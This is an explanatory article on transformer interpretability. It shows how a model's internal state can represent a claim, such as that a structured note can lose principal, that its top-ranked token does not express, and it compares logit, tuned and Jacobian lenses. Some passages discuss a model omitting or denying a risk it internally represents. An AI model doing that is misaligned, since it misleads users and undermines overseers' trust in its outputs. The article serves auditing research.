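# Claims a Language Model Represents Internally but Does Not Express in Its Top-Ranked Next Token

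## How an internal state becomes a next token

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. People see little of a model besides these picked tokens.

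A language model computes a list of several thousand numbers before it picks each token, and that list can hold much more information than the top-ranked token shows. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from their internal workings, have built tools to read these lists directly. Sometimes a tool recovers a specific claim, such as that an investment can lose money, when the most likely next token gives no sign of it. How much weight such a reading deserves depends on how the model turns the numbers into a token.

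### From token to vector and back

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in mathematical notation. For example, the openly released model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers, and vectors of 2,880 numbers (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

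The model first looks up the current token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of 2,880 numbers for each token. The current token's row becomes the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*, or internal state.

Each layer then makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from other positions (more on this below), and a feed-forward block does further computation on the position by itself. Writing $x^{l}$ for the state after layer $l$,

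$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Layers only add to the state and never overwrite it, so after 36 layers the state is the sum of 73 vectors, the original embedding and two contributions from each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described this fully in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that information stays in the stream once a layer has added it, unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

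At the first layer the stream encodes little more than which token is there. At the last, one fixed operation gives the prediction:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)).$$

Here $h$ is the final-layer state at the last position of the text so far, a column of $d = 2{,}880$ numbers. The function $\text{norm}$ rescales it. In gpt-oss and many other recent models, it divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, so the result depends almost entirely on the direction of $h$, not its length. $W_U$ is the *unembedding matrix*, with one row per vocabulary token and $d$ columns, or about 579 million numbers for this model. The product $z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h)$ is a vector of raw scores, called *logits*, with one for each token. Each logit is the dot product of $\text{norm}(h)$ with that token's row, so it measures how far the rescaled state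 points along the row.

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "in", with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Logits of 15, 13 and 11 would give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits.

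The *top-ranked token* is the one with the highest logit, and greedy decoding always emits it. Many deployed systems sample from $p$ instead, which leaves the ranking unchanged but means that "a" would appear about once in nine tries.

$W_U$ has far more rows than columns, so unless the matrix is degenerate, two different normalized states always produce different lists of logits. In principle, the full list therefore preserves the whole normalized state, and the large loss of information comes when a single token is chosen. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which models exchange internal states instead of text, reports that one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits, around 15 to 17 for typical vocabularies (17.6 for gpt-oss), while the raw capacity of a state exceeds 40,000 bits. The second figure is generous because it counts the bits needed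 to store the state's numbers, and nobody has shown that a model uses most of them. But even a very small fraction of that capacity would far exceed what one token can convey.

Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of wide models mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the others free for layers to store information. If two internal states differ along a direction to which the unembedding matrix gives little weight, the difference still reaches the logits but may change them too little to affect the ranking of tokens.

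### What later positions can read

If the chosen token were the only thing a position handed on, whatever else its state held would vanish at every step. Attention is the reason it doesn't. For a position $i$, one attention head (a layer has many, working in parallel) computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j^{\,l-1},$$

where $x_j^{\,l-1}$ is the state at position $j$ coming out of the layer below, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that determine which part of that state the head picks up and how it writes the result, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are non-negative numbers that say how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The weights come from a softmax over match scores between the two positions. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw on earlier positions and on itself, never on later ones.

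The formula contains the states $x_j$ but no chosen tokens, so information can travel from an earlier position to a later one by two routes. The token chosen at position $j$, which carries about 17 bits, becomes the input at position $j+1$. The intermediate states at position $j$ are also directly available to every later position, regardless of which token ranked highest there. In practice, the software stores the needed projections of these states in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Attention never reads the last layer's output, because no further layer follows it, so that state is used only for the unembedding.

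Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways a model might use the second route for things it isn't about to output. In "pre-caching", training leads the model to compute something at one position purely because it will help later. With "breadcrumbs", the features that help at the current position also happen to help later. They trained small two-layer transformers on an artificial task whose answer at one position often required the sines of ten earlier inputs. Normally trained models computed each sine at its own position, before it was needed. When the researchers blocked the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions, performance became much worse. In one setting, the loss rose from 0.003 to 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary language, GPT-2-sized models showed little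 pre-caching, but the effect grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the computation before the output has in common with the model's later decision states. With strings from a formal grammar, the connection faded within a few tokens, but on another task it held steady or grew beyond the next token. Under either of the two explanations, a state could contain something that its own top-ranked token doesn't reveal and that a later position uses.

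Current models differ from the textbook picture in ways that affect how their internal states can be read. In gpt-oss, every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel vectors. A learned mixture reduces these to a single vector before each layer and spreads it out again afterwards. The V4 models also compress the cached keys and values of several positions into one entry. Because "the state at this position" is no longer one obvious vector, anyone reading it has to specify what they are reading.

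To make the assistants people use, developers first train a network like the one described so far to predict text (trillions of tokens of it, for gpt-oss), then train it further to follow requests. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. The further training usually involves example answers to imitate and then reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. DeepSeek, for instance, trains separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding and other domains, then distills them into one model. Developers also give the text a fixed layout, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and whose it is. The further training changes the weights, and therefore the states, but not the formula for $p$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from 2026, compared a model before and after this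 training using a lens (a method that turns an intermediate state into a ranked list of words). After the training, the lens produced words for an assistant's reactions, including safety concerns, at positions inside the user's message, before the reply had begun.

### Concepts and claims

Finding the word "loss" in an internal state doesn't show what the state represents about loss. A *concept* such as "loss" or "principal" (the sum originally invested) is not true or false by itself, but concepts can be combined into a *claim* that is, such as "this note can lose principal". Philosophers call this a proposition. Chalmers (2025) gives an example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "loss" and "principal" would both be active for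 a note that protects principal against loss.

So something in the state has to tie the concepts together, and there is some evidence of what this looks like. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, using sentences such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." Detecting the names and countries isn't enough to determine who lives where. But the activation at each of these words behaves roughly like a sum of two parts, one for the word's content and one for binding, and the binding parts match for words that belong together. Altering the binding parts switches the pairs, so that the model places Alice in Peru. This is a very simple case, with a short list of possible names and attributes and one relation at a time. "Can lose" is harder to bind because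 it has a modal verb and implied conditions.

Finding a complete claim in a model's internal state does not establish whether the model believes it. Chalmers points out that a system can hold a proposition as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition, with very different results. If someone recovers "this note can lose principal" from an internal state, that state might reflect the model's own assessment, the user's worry or just the question being asked.

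### "Represented", "expressed" and "knows"

Having the information somewhere in the state is too weak a test of whether a claim is represented, because it is nearly always met. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers the state at the last position almost surely identifies the entire prompt. The state depends so smoothly on the model's weights that, for any two different prompts, the weight settings that give them the same state make up either all settings or a set of zero volume. At least one setting always gives the two prompts different states, so the set must have zero volume. Random initialization therefore misses it with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't lead into it. The proof doesn't cover coarse rounding of the numbers, which many deployed models use. Billions of comparisons across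 six models found no two prompts with the same state.

Suppose the prompt contains the terms of an investment. The last state determines the prompt, so it also determines whatever follows from those terms. That isn't enough to show that the state represents those conclusions, because a printed prospectus determines them in the same sense, and nobody would say the prospectus represents a conclusion that no one has drawn. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a related problem, reconstructing a prompt from its states, as one with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

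A *represented claim* is a proposition that a stated reading method recovers from internal states. "The model knows X" is shorthand for "X can be recovered by this method", which is also how *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of Oliver's Notes, treats the phrase. It doesn't imply that the model believes X, is aware of it, or uses it. Chalmers distinguishes theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about from theories on which representation depends on how the state is used downstream, and notes that more and more theories appeal to both. Recovering a claim is evidence that the state carries the information, but evidence that the model uses it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the state to see what happens to the output. A failed recovery proves little, since a different method might succeed. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 post that introduced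 the first widely used lens, warned that activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot show.

An *expressed claim* is a proposition that the model's output asserts, in the next token or later in the reply. The definition includes the rest of the reply because most tokens assert nothing on their own. If a reply about an investment note opens with "The", the model has neither expressed nor withheld a claim about whether the note can lose principal. But if the question is "Can this note lose principal?", answering "Yes" or "No" commits the model at once. Even then, the token probabilities are worth checking before examining the network's internals, because they can show a near tie that the top-ranked token hides, such as "No" at 55% and "Yes" at 45%.

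We then need to check whether a stated method can recover the claim "this note can lose principal" from the internal states that produce a next token, when the top-ranked token asserts something else or nothing. We also need to check whether the claim appears elsewhere in the reply.

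## A worked example with loss of principal

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The note pays 9% a year and is linked to a share index. If the index falls by half, the investor will", and its top-ranked next token is " receive" (including the leading space). That word fits whether the note repays everything or only half, so it doesn't show whether the model's internal state represents the claim "this note can lose principal", meaning that the investor may get back less than they put in.

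The product is a structured note, a bond with a built-in derivative that ties its return to something else, here a share index. The *Investor Bulletin* on structured notes from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains how these notes can lose money. Some promise to repay the principal at maturity, but with many others a fall in the index can cost the investor some or all of it. In one design, if the index drops below a "knock-in" level during the term and ends lower than it started, the repayment may shrink in line with the index. An investor who put in $1,000 would then get back $500 if the index had halved. Three years of interest at 9% would add $270, leaving a loss of $230, and the investor can also lose interest payments if the index falls below the knock-in level.

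The loss depends on the note's terms. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, gives the example of a note with a 10% buffer, where the investor bears only the part of a fall beyond the first 10%. If the index falls by 50%, the investor loses 40% and gets back $600 of a $1,000 investment. According to separate SEC guidance, an investor who holds a principal-protected note to maturity typically gets back at least some of the principal and perhaps all of it. Even full protection depends on the issuer's finances, because an issuer that defaults may not repay.

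The prompt doesn't specify the terms, so it isn't enough to calculate how much this investor gets back. But "this note can lose principal" is true whichever of these terms apply, which makes it a convenient claim to look for.

No published study appears to have looked for this claim in a model's internal states. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) probably comes closest, applying a lens to GPT-2 on financial prompts. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of patterns that researchers have extracted from models' activations, lists one in Llama-3.1-8B under the label "content related to investment and financial risk disclosures". GPT-4o-mini wrote that label, which names a topic rather than a claim. The example here is therefore constructed, and its numbers are illustrative.

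### The arithmetic

Suppose a model's states have only two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens. The first number, *frame*, measures how strongly the sentence calls for a verb that introduces an outcome. The second, *loss*, measures how strongly the state represents a loss of principal. Real coordinates don't come with labels like these. If the state is (2, 3) and we ignore normalization for now, the logit for "receive", whose row in the unembedding matrix is (2, 0), is 2 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 4. The table repeats the calculation for the other tokens, and then for a state in which *loss* is 0.

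| Token | Row | Logit, loss = 3 | Probability | Logit, loss = 0 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.87 |
| lose | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.02 |
| still | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.12 |

"Receive" ranks first in both cases. It would rank first for any value of loss below 4, because its logit is twice frame, which is 4 here, and the logit of "lose" equals loss. Someone who sees just the top-ranked token learns only that loss is less than twice frame. They can't tell whether the state represents the risk strongly or not at all.

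The full set of probabilities gives much more away. Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{receive}}}{p_{\text{still}}} = 2\,\text{frame} - \text{frame} = \text{frame}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{\text{lose}}}{p_{\text{still}}} = \text{loss} - \text{frame}.$$

From the first set of probabilities, $\ln(0.67/0.09) \approx 2$ and $\ln(0.24/0.09) \approx 1$, so frame is 2 and loss is 3. This calculation doesn't require access to the network's internals. A similar approach also works on real models. Nikolaou and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a separate network to turn a model's next-token probabilities back into text, though without a guarantee of an exact match.

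### Directions the unembedding does not read

We can add a third coordinate, *exposure*, for how strongly the state represents that the note lacks protection. If every token has a zero in that coordinate, the rows become (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The logits are then the same whether exposure is 0, 6 or 600, so exposure can't be recovered even from the complete list of probabilities.

A later position can still use it. Suppose the model has emitted "receive" and must choose between "only" and "full", and that the new position's own computation gives these tokens logits of 1 and 3. An attention head looks back at the earlier position with weight 0.5, picks up exposure, and writes it in a direction that raises the logit of "only". If exposure is 6, "only" rises to 4 and its probability is 0.73. If exposure is 0, it stays at 1 and its probability is 0.12. Whether the reply runs "receive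 only half" or "receive full repayment" therefore turns on a number that left no mark on the probabilities one step before. (The head has to find exposure in a layer below the last.)

Normalization reveals a little about the exposure. It rescales the whole state, so a large exposure shrinks frame and loss together. This moves the logits closer together and flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Someone who knew the exact rule could use the flattening to work out the size of the exposure, but not its sign. With hundreds of unread coordinates, they could recover only the combined size.

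*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves a general version. The proof splits the state into one part that is enough to determine the next-token probabilities and another that the unembedding ignores, and the ignored part takes a random step at each position. The model can still predict the next token as well as any model could, however far the ignored part moves. Good next-token prediction therefore doesn't limit what the ignored part contains. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't establish what trained networks store there.

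In trained networks, "unread" is a matter of degree. Researchers measure it with the singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the state and the factor by which the unembedding matrix scales each one. In the toy model, the factors are about 2.24 for frame, 1 for loss and 0 for exposure. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest factors in the Llama 2 models and called them "dark". The 13-billion-parameter version has 256 of them among its 5,120 dimensions. His starting idea, similar to the exposure example, was that a model might use these directions to hold long-range information without disturbing the next token.

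Cancedda found parts of the network that write to the dark directions, and deleting the dark component made the model's predictions much worse. This happened because the dark directions let attention heads put unneeded weight where it does no harm. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch puts them on the marker that opens every text. Replacing the dark components at all the other positions with those from unrelated texts did not cause the same damage.

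That result counts against the idea that Llama 2 routinely stores content such as "unprotected note" in its least-read directions. It doesn't exclude the idea, because the test measured average prediction error on 405 ordinary prompts, and something that matters for a few sentences about structured notes would barely change the average. Later work has left the question open. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the weakly read directions hold a substantial part of the state's length, and that the patterns it found there are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) examines dark components at ordinary positions, whose role Cancedda had left unsettled, and connects them to how a model uses its context. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues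 that, for their size, these directions matter a good deal for the very next token. A large enough component along a weakly read direction still changes the logits, because the amplification factor is small but not zero.

So exposure is best treated as a limiting case. The unembedding reads the *loss* coordinate, but other contributions to the logits outweigh it, and that is enough to keep a claim out of the top-ranked token.

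### Four degrees of non-expression

"The model didn't say it" can describe four quite different situations.

In the mildest case, the words for the claim are probable but not top-ranked. With loss at 3, "lose" has a probability of 0.24, so about one sampled reply in four would begin with it. This is normal in next-token prediction, where many of the tokens ranked below the top one could also have started a true sentence. The lower-ranked word may not even express a different claim, since "lose half" and "receive only half" describe the same outcome.

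A claim can also be improbable at this position and still appear a few words later, in which case the reply hasn't omitted it. With loss at 0 and exposure at 6, "lose" has a probability of only 0.02, but the reply is likely to continue "receive only half". In English the amount comes after the verb, and the rest of any claim longer than one token must appear at later positions.

The later statement doesn't show that the claim was already in the earlier state. *LatentTriad* (2026), a study of how to detect malicious add-ons for AI agents, compared a classifier trained on the state before the first output token with the judgment the model wrote out from the same prompts. When the model had to infer the risk for itself, the classifier was right about 53% of the time on both a Llama and a Qwen model. After writing 512 tokens, the models themselves were right 77% and 95% of the time. The study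 notes that the early state may still have contained the information in a form the classifier missed. But we would also expect this gap if the models worked out the risk as they wrote. A model that writes "receive only half" may likewise have settled on "half" only after writing "receive".

Suppose instead that someone asks whether the note is suitable for a cautious saver, and every sampled reply discusses the 9% and the index without mentioning that the saver could get back less than they put in. This suggests an omission, but establishing it takes many samples. If a model mentions the loss in 5% of its replies, the chance of seeing no mention in 20 replies is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until there are 59 replies. The replies also have to be long enough. In the *LatentTriad* experiment, the Qwen model scored only 23% when the researchers cut it off at 96 tokens,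 mostly because 286 of its 384 answers had not yet reached the required format. At 512 tokens, only two answers failed that way.

In the most extreme case, the replies deny the claim, as in "The investor will receive the full principal back, whatever the index does." If a reading method recovers "this note can lose principal" from the same model on the same prompt, the output contradicts the reading. The denial is also false for this note, since even a principal-protected note can lose principal if its issuer defaults.

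Only absence and denial suggest that the model has left something out, and even they don't prove it. The claim might be irrelevant to the question (a user who asks when the interest arrives needn't hear about the index), or the reading might be wrong or reflect the user's worry. It is not unusual in itself for an auditor to find "receive" at the top of the ranking and "lose" somewhere in the internal state.

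### Room for a claim

A common argument for expecting hidden claims starts by comparing the size of a model's internal state with the information in one token. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly released instruction-tuned model from Meta, has 80 layers and states of 8,192 numbers, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face's copy of the file for the earlier Llama-3-70B-Instruct lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. One token from that vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, while a state of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, as much as about 7,700 tokens.

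Next-token prediction seems to need only a small part of this space. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) cites experiments in which a lens limited to 3% to 10% of a state's dimensions performed as well as one that could use them all. In a state of 8,192 numbers, that would be about 250 to 820 dimensions. This shows that the information about the next token is compact. As the paper points out, it doesn't show how much information the rest of the state holds.

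In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tried to find how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze a model's weights, put one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens at 99% accuracy. The limit fell to 792 tokens when the text was random words, which the model cannot guess from context. In both cases the vector supplied somewhat under 5,000 bits, which is hundreds of times more than one token carries but only about 7% of what the vector's 4,096 numbers could store at 16-bit precision.

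However, these vectors are poor evidence about what a model's own states contain, because the researchers searched for them and a model doesn't produce them when it reads a prompt. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tightened the method until the model reproduced about 1,440 tokens perfectly on average, then tested it on other tasks with the vector in place. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped, even with the original text still in front of it, and it lost almost all of its ability when it had to write its answers. They conclude that the vector can steer the model into reciting the text without encoding anything the model can use flexibly. A vector that makes a model recite a prospectus word for word may therefore not help it answer whether the note can lose principal.

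The capacity argument has a simpler problem. "Can this note lose principal, yes or no?" takes one bit to answer, and a token can carry 17. If the top-ranked token omits the claim, that is because the position after "the investor will" calls for a verb, not because the token is too small. A state has room for the verb, the claim and much else, but only reading the actual state can show whether the claim is there.

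### What states carry about later text

Such readings find information about words the model has not yet produced. One clear example is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound of the following word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a probe on the model's internal state at the position where the article is its top-ranked next token. In late layers, the probe's five best guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions.

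The evidence for whole paragraphs is weaker but more relevant to claims. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, at the blank line between two paragraphs. The next token at that position is only the first word of the new paragraph, but they tried to recover the whole paragraph from these states in two ways. They copied the states into a fresh run of the same model whose only input was a blank line, and let it generate text. They also trained a linear map from the states to the vectors of a text autoencoder, a separate system that turns a passage into a vector and back.

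Copying the states scored 0.43 and the trained map scored 0.55 on a similarity scale where unrelated writing from a blank context scored 0.20 and rewriting with the full context scored 0.82. Giving the fresh run the first five real tokens of the paragraph scored 0.50. One position's states therefore helped roughly as much as five tokens of the coming text, which extend well beyond the next token.

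The trained map identified the paragraph's general subject area in 76% of cases, compared with 4% for the blank context, but it matched the paragraph in moderate detail in only 3%. Copying the states identified the subject less often (43%) but matched the detail more often (15%). That the note can lose principal is a detail, so these figures suggest that someone reading the state before a paragraph about the note would have a fair chance of recovering "investment risk" and a much smaller chance of recovering who loses what.

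The information also appeared late. In a further test on Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues had the model write about two unrelated topics, separated by a blank line, and copied states from positions around that line. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. If a reply praises the 9% in its first paragraph and discusses the risks in its second, the states in the first paragraph may show little sign of the risks.

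Predictions of exact words lose accuracy within a few tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that on general text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that during step-by-step reasoning, top-5 accuracy passed 50% only for the next two tokens, except on tasks with a very regular structure. Broad properties of a reply seem to be predictable further ahead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites studies that used a model's internal states at the prompt to predict a reply's length, its number of reasoning steps and the choices of characters in a story. A claim is less specific than an exact word but more specific than a reply's length, and I know of no reason to expect it to behave exactly like either.

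*Before the Choice* (2026) describes the most direct parallel to the note, citing experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in which, on several tasks, internal states kept information about correct continuations that the model never used. It lists three explanations for such a signal, which can all hold at once. First, the state may encode how things in the situation relate to each other. For the note, it would link "index" to "repayment". Second, the model may have worked out where each alternative leads, which for the note would include that a fall by half can leave the investor with $500. Third, the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself. For the note, it would have seen enough structured notes to supply "can lose principal" from the words "linked to a share index" alone.

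## Reading an internal state as a list of words

Any decoder can add something that isn't in the state it reads, but one decoder, the unembedding matrix, is already part of the model. The simplest lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's state instead of the last layer's, which is possible because the states at all layers have the same number of coordinates. Two lenses developed later first multiply the earlier state by another matrix, and the choice of that matrix can determine whether "lose" or "receive" ranks first.

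### Three lenses and the questions they answer

The *logit lens*, which *interpreting GPT* introduced in 2020, applies the model's final readout to the state $h^{l}$ after layer $l$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{l})).$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. On a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the layers before the last often gave plausible but wrong guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, while the correct word was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense.

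The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that this works. A model could rotate its state at every layer and still make the same predictions, and the unembedding matrix would then turn the earlier states into gibberish. *interpreting GPT* suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its state this way. Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. The coordinates therefore keep roughly the same meaning from layer to layer, though earlier layers match the output less closely.

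In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch with the *tuned lens*, which gives each layer its own matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)).$$

Training on a large body of text adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens therefore estimates, from a given internal state, what the model will end up predicting.

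The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from its state at each layer, which makes it poorly suited to finding claims the model doesn't express. If the training succeeded completely, the lens would show the top-ranked next token at every layer, and an auditor would learn nothing beyond what the output already shows. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have 8 legs. A state that represents "spider" predicts "8" well, so the training rewards the lens for reading that state as "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, expect the same bias.

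The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also puts a matrix between the state and the unembedding, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. It records what small changes to a state do. Imagine nudging the state at layer $l$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount and letting the change pass through the remaining layers. The final-layer state moves a little at position $t$, and also at later positions $t'$, because attention carries the change forward. For tiny nudges the movement is proportional to the nudge, and the table of proportions is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages these matrices over positions and over about 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

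$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h^{l}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,h^{l})).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. For a model with states of 2,880 numbers, $J_l$ holds about 8.3 million numbers per layer. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis, explains how to compute them. Each backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives in training) gives one row of the matrix, so each prompt requires one pass per number in the state. Once the matrix is computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

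The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from how a particular prompt uses that state. In the prompt about webs, a nudge toward "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a story about a garden shed, the same nudge would probably make "spider" more likely. Averaging over a thousand varied prompts dilutes the prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency to say "spider". The J-lens therefore shows which words a state disposes the model to say, now or later, in an average context. If a direction makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the effects may cancel out in the average.

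The toy model with *frame*, *loss* and *exposure* shows how far the three lenses can disagree about one state. Suppose that at a middle layer frame is 1, loss is 3 and exposure is 6. A later layer always adds 1 to frame, which produces the final state from the earlier example. A fourth coordinate, *limit*, is 0 here and feeds the token "only". If we ignore normalization as before, the logit lens scores the state as it stands. The tuned lens has learned to add 1 to frame, because that makes it match the final prediction exactly. The J-lens leaves out the added 1, because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative.

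Suppose the J-lens averages over the present position and four later ones. A nudge to frame or loss moves the final state only at the present position, so its average effect is 1/5 = 0.2. A nudge to exposure changes no score at the present position, but an attention head copies half of it into limit at each of the four later positions, so its average effect is (4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.4.

| Token | Logit lens score | Tuned lens score | J-lens score |
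|---|---|---|---|
| receive | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| lose | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| still | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| only | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The top words for the same state are "lose", "receive" and "only". The tuned lens shows the next token. The logit lens shows the loss but not the exposure, which doesn't affect the unembedding matrix's output. The J-lens shows the exposure because later positions use it.

I chose these numbers so that the lenses would give different results. In real models, the logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last several layers. At other depths, most of the J-lens's measured advantage seems to come from the later positions. In Anthropic's comparisons, a version restricted to the present token did only mildly better than the logit lens. For the note, the later positions are the ones that matter, because the amount the investor gets back comes after the verb.

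### What the J-lens finds in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested the J-lens mainly on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt is an instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, and the model only counts to five. As it counts, the J-lens lists "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In another example, the model copies the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 mentally. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lists go from "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers they switch to "edly", the next piece of the word. For the prompt about webs, "spider" appears at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the output.

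Other readings look more like assessments, so they are closer to a claim about an investment. When the model reads code that contains a mistake, the lists show that it has detected the bug. When it reads a protein's raw sequence, they contain the protein's biological function. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lists included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although its reply didn't mention the results. None of these words was a likely next token at the position where it appeared.

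The useful readings come from layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers, the lists are mostly noise. Within this range, the same word often stays at the top over several neighboring positions, as expected for a topic or judgment that lasts beyond a single token. After 92%, the lists quickly begin to match the next token. For the note, "receive" should therefore dominate the last few layers whatever else the model represents, and an auditor would have to look for "loss" in earlier layers.

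The researchers drew these boundaries with the J-lens itself, so the noise below layer 38 could be a failure of the lens. To check the lower boundary without the lens, they replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and followed the state through the layers. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model does change at that depth, though early layers might still hold words that the lens can't read.

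A missing word is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to continue a passage with fixed-width lines. It broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires some count of characters, yet no numbers appeared in the lists. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Similarly, the model continued a sentence with an adjective where the grammar called for one, but "adjective" appeared in the lists only if the question asked for the part of speech. In both cases the model used the information without holding it in a form the J-lens can read. If a user asks when the note's interest arrives, "loss" may therefore not appear in the lists, even though the model would correctly answer a question about risk.

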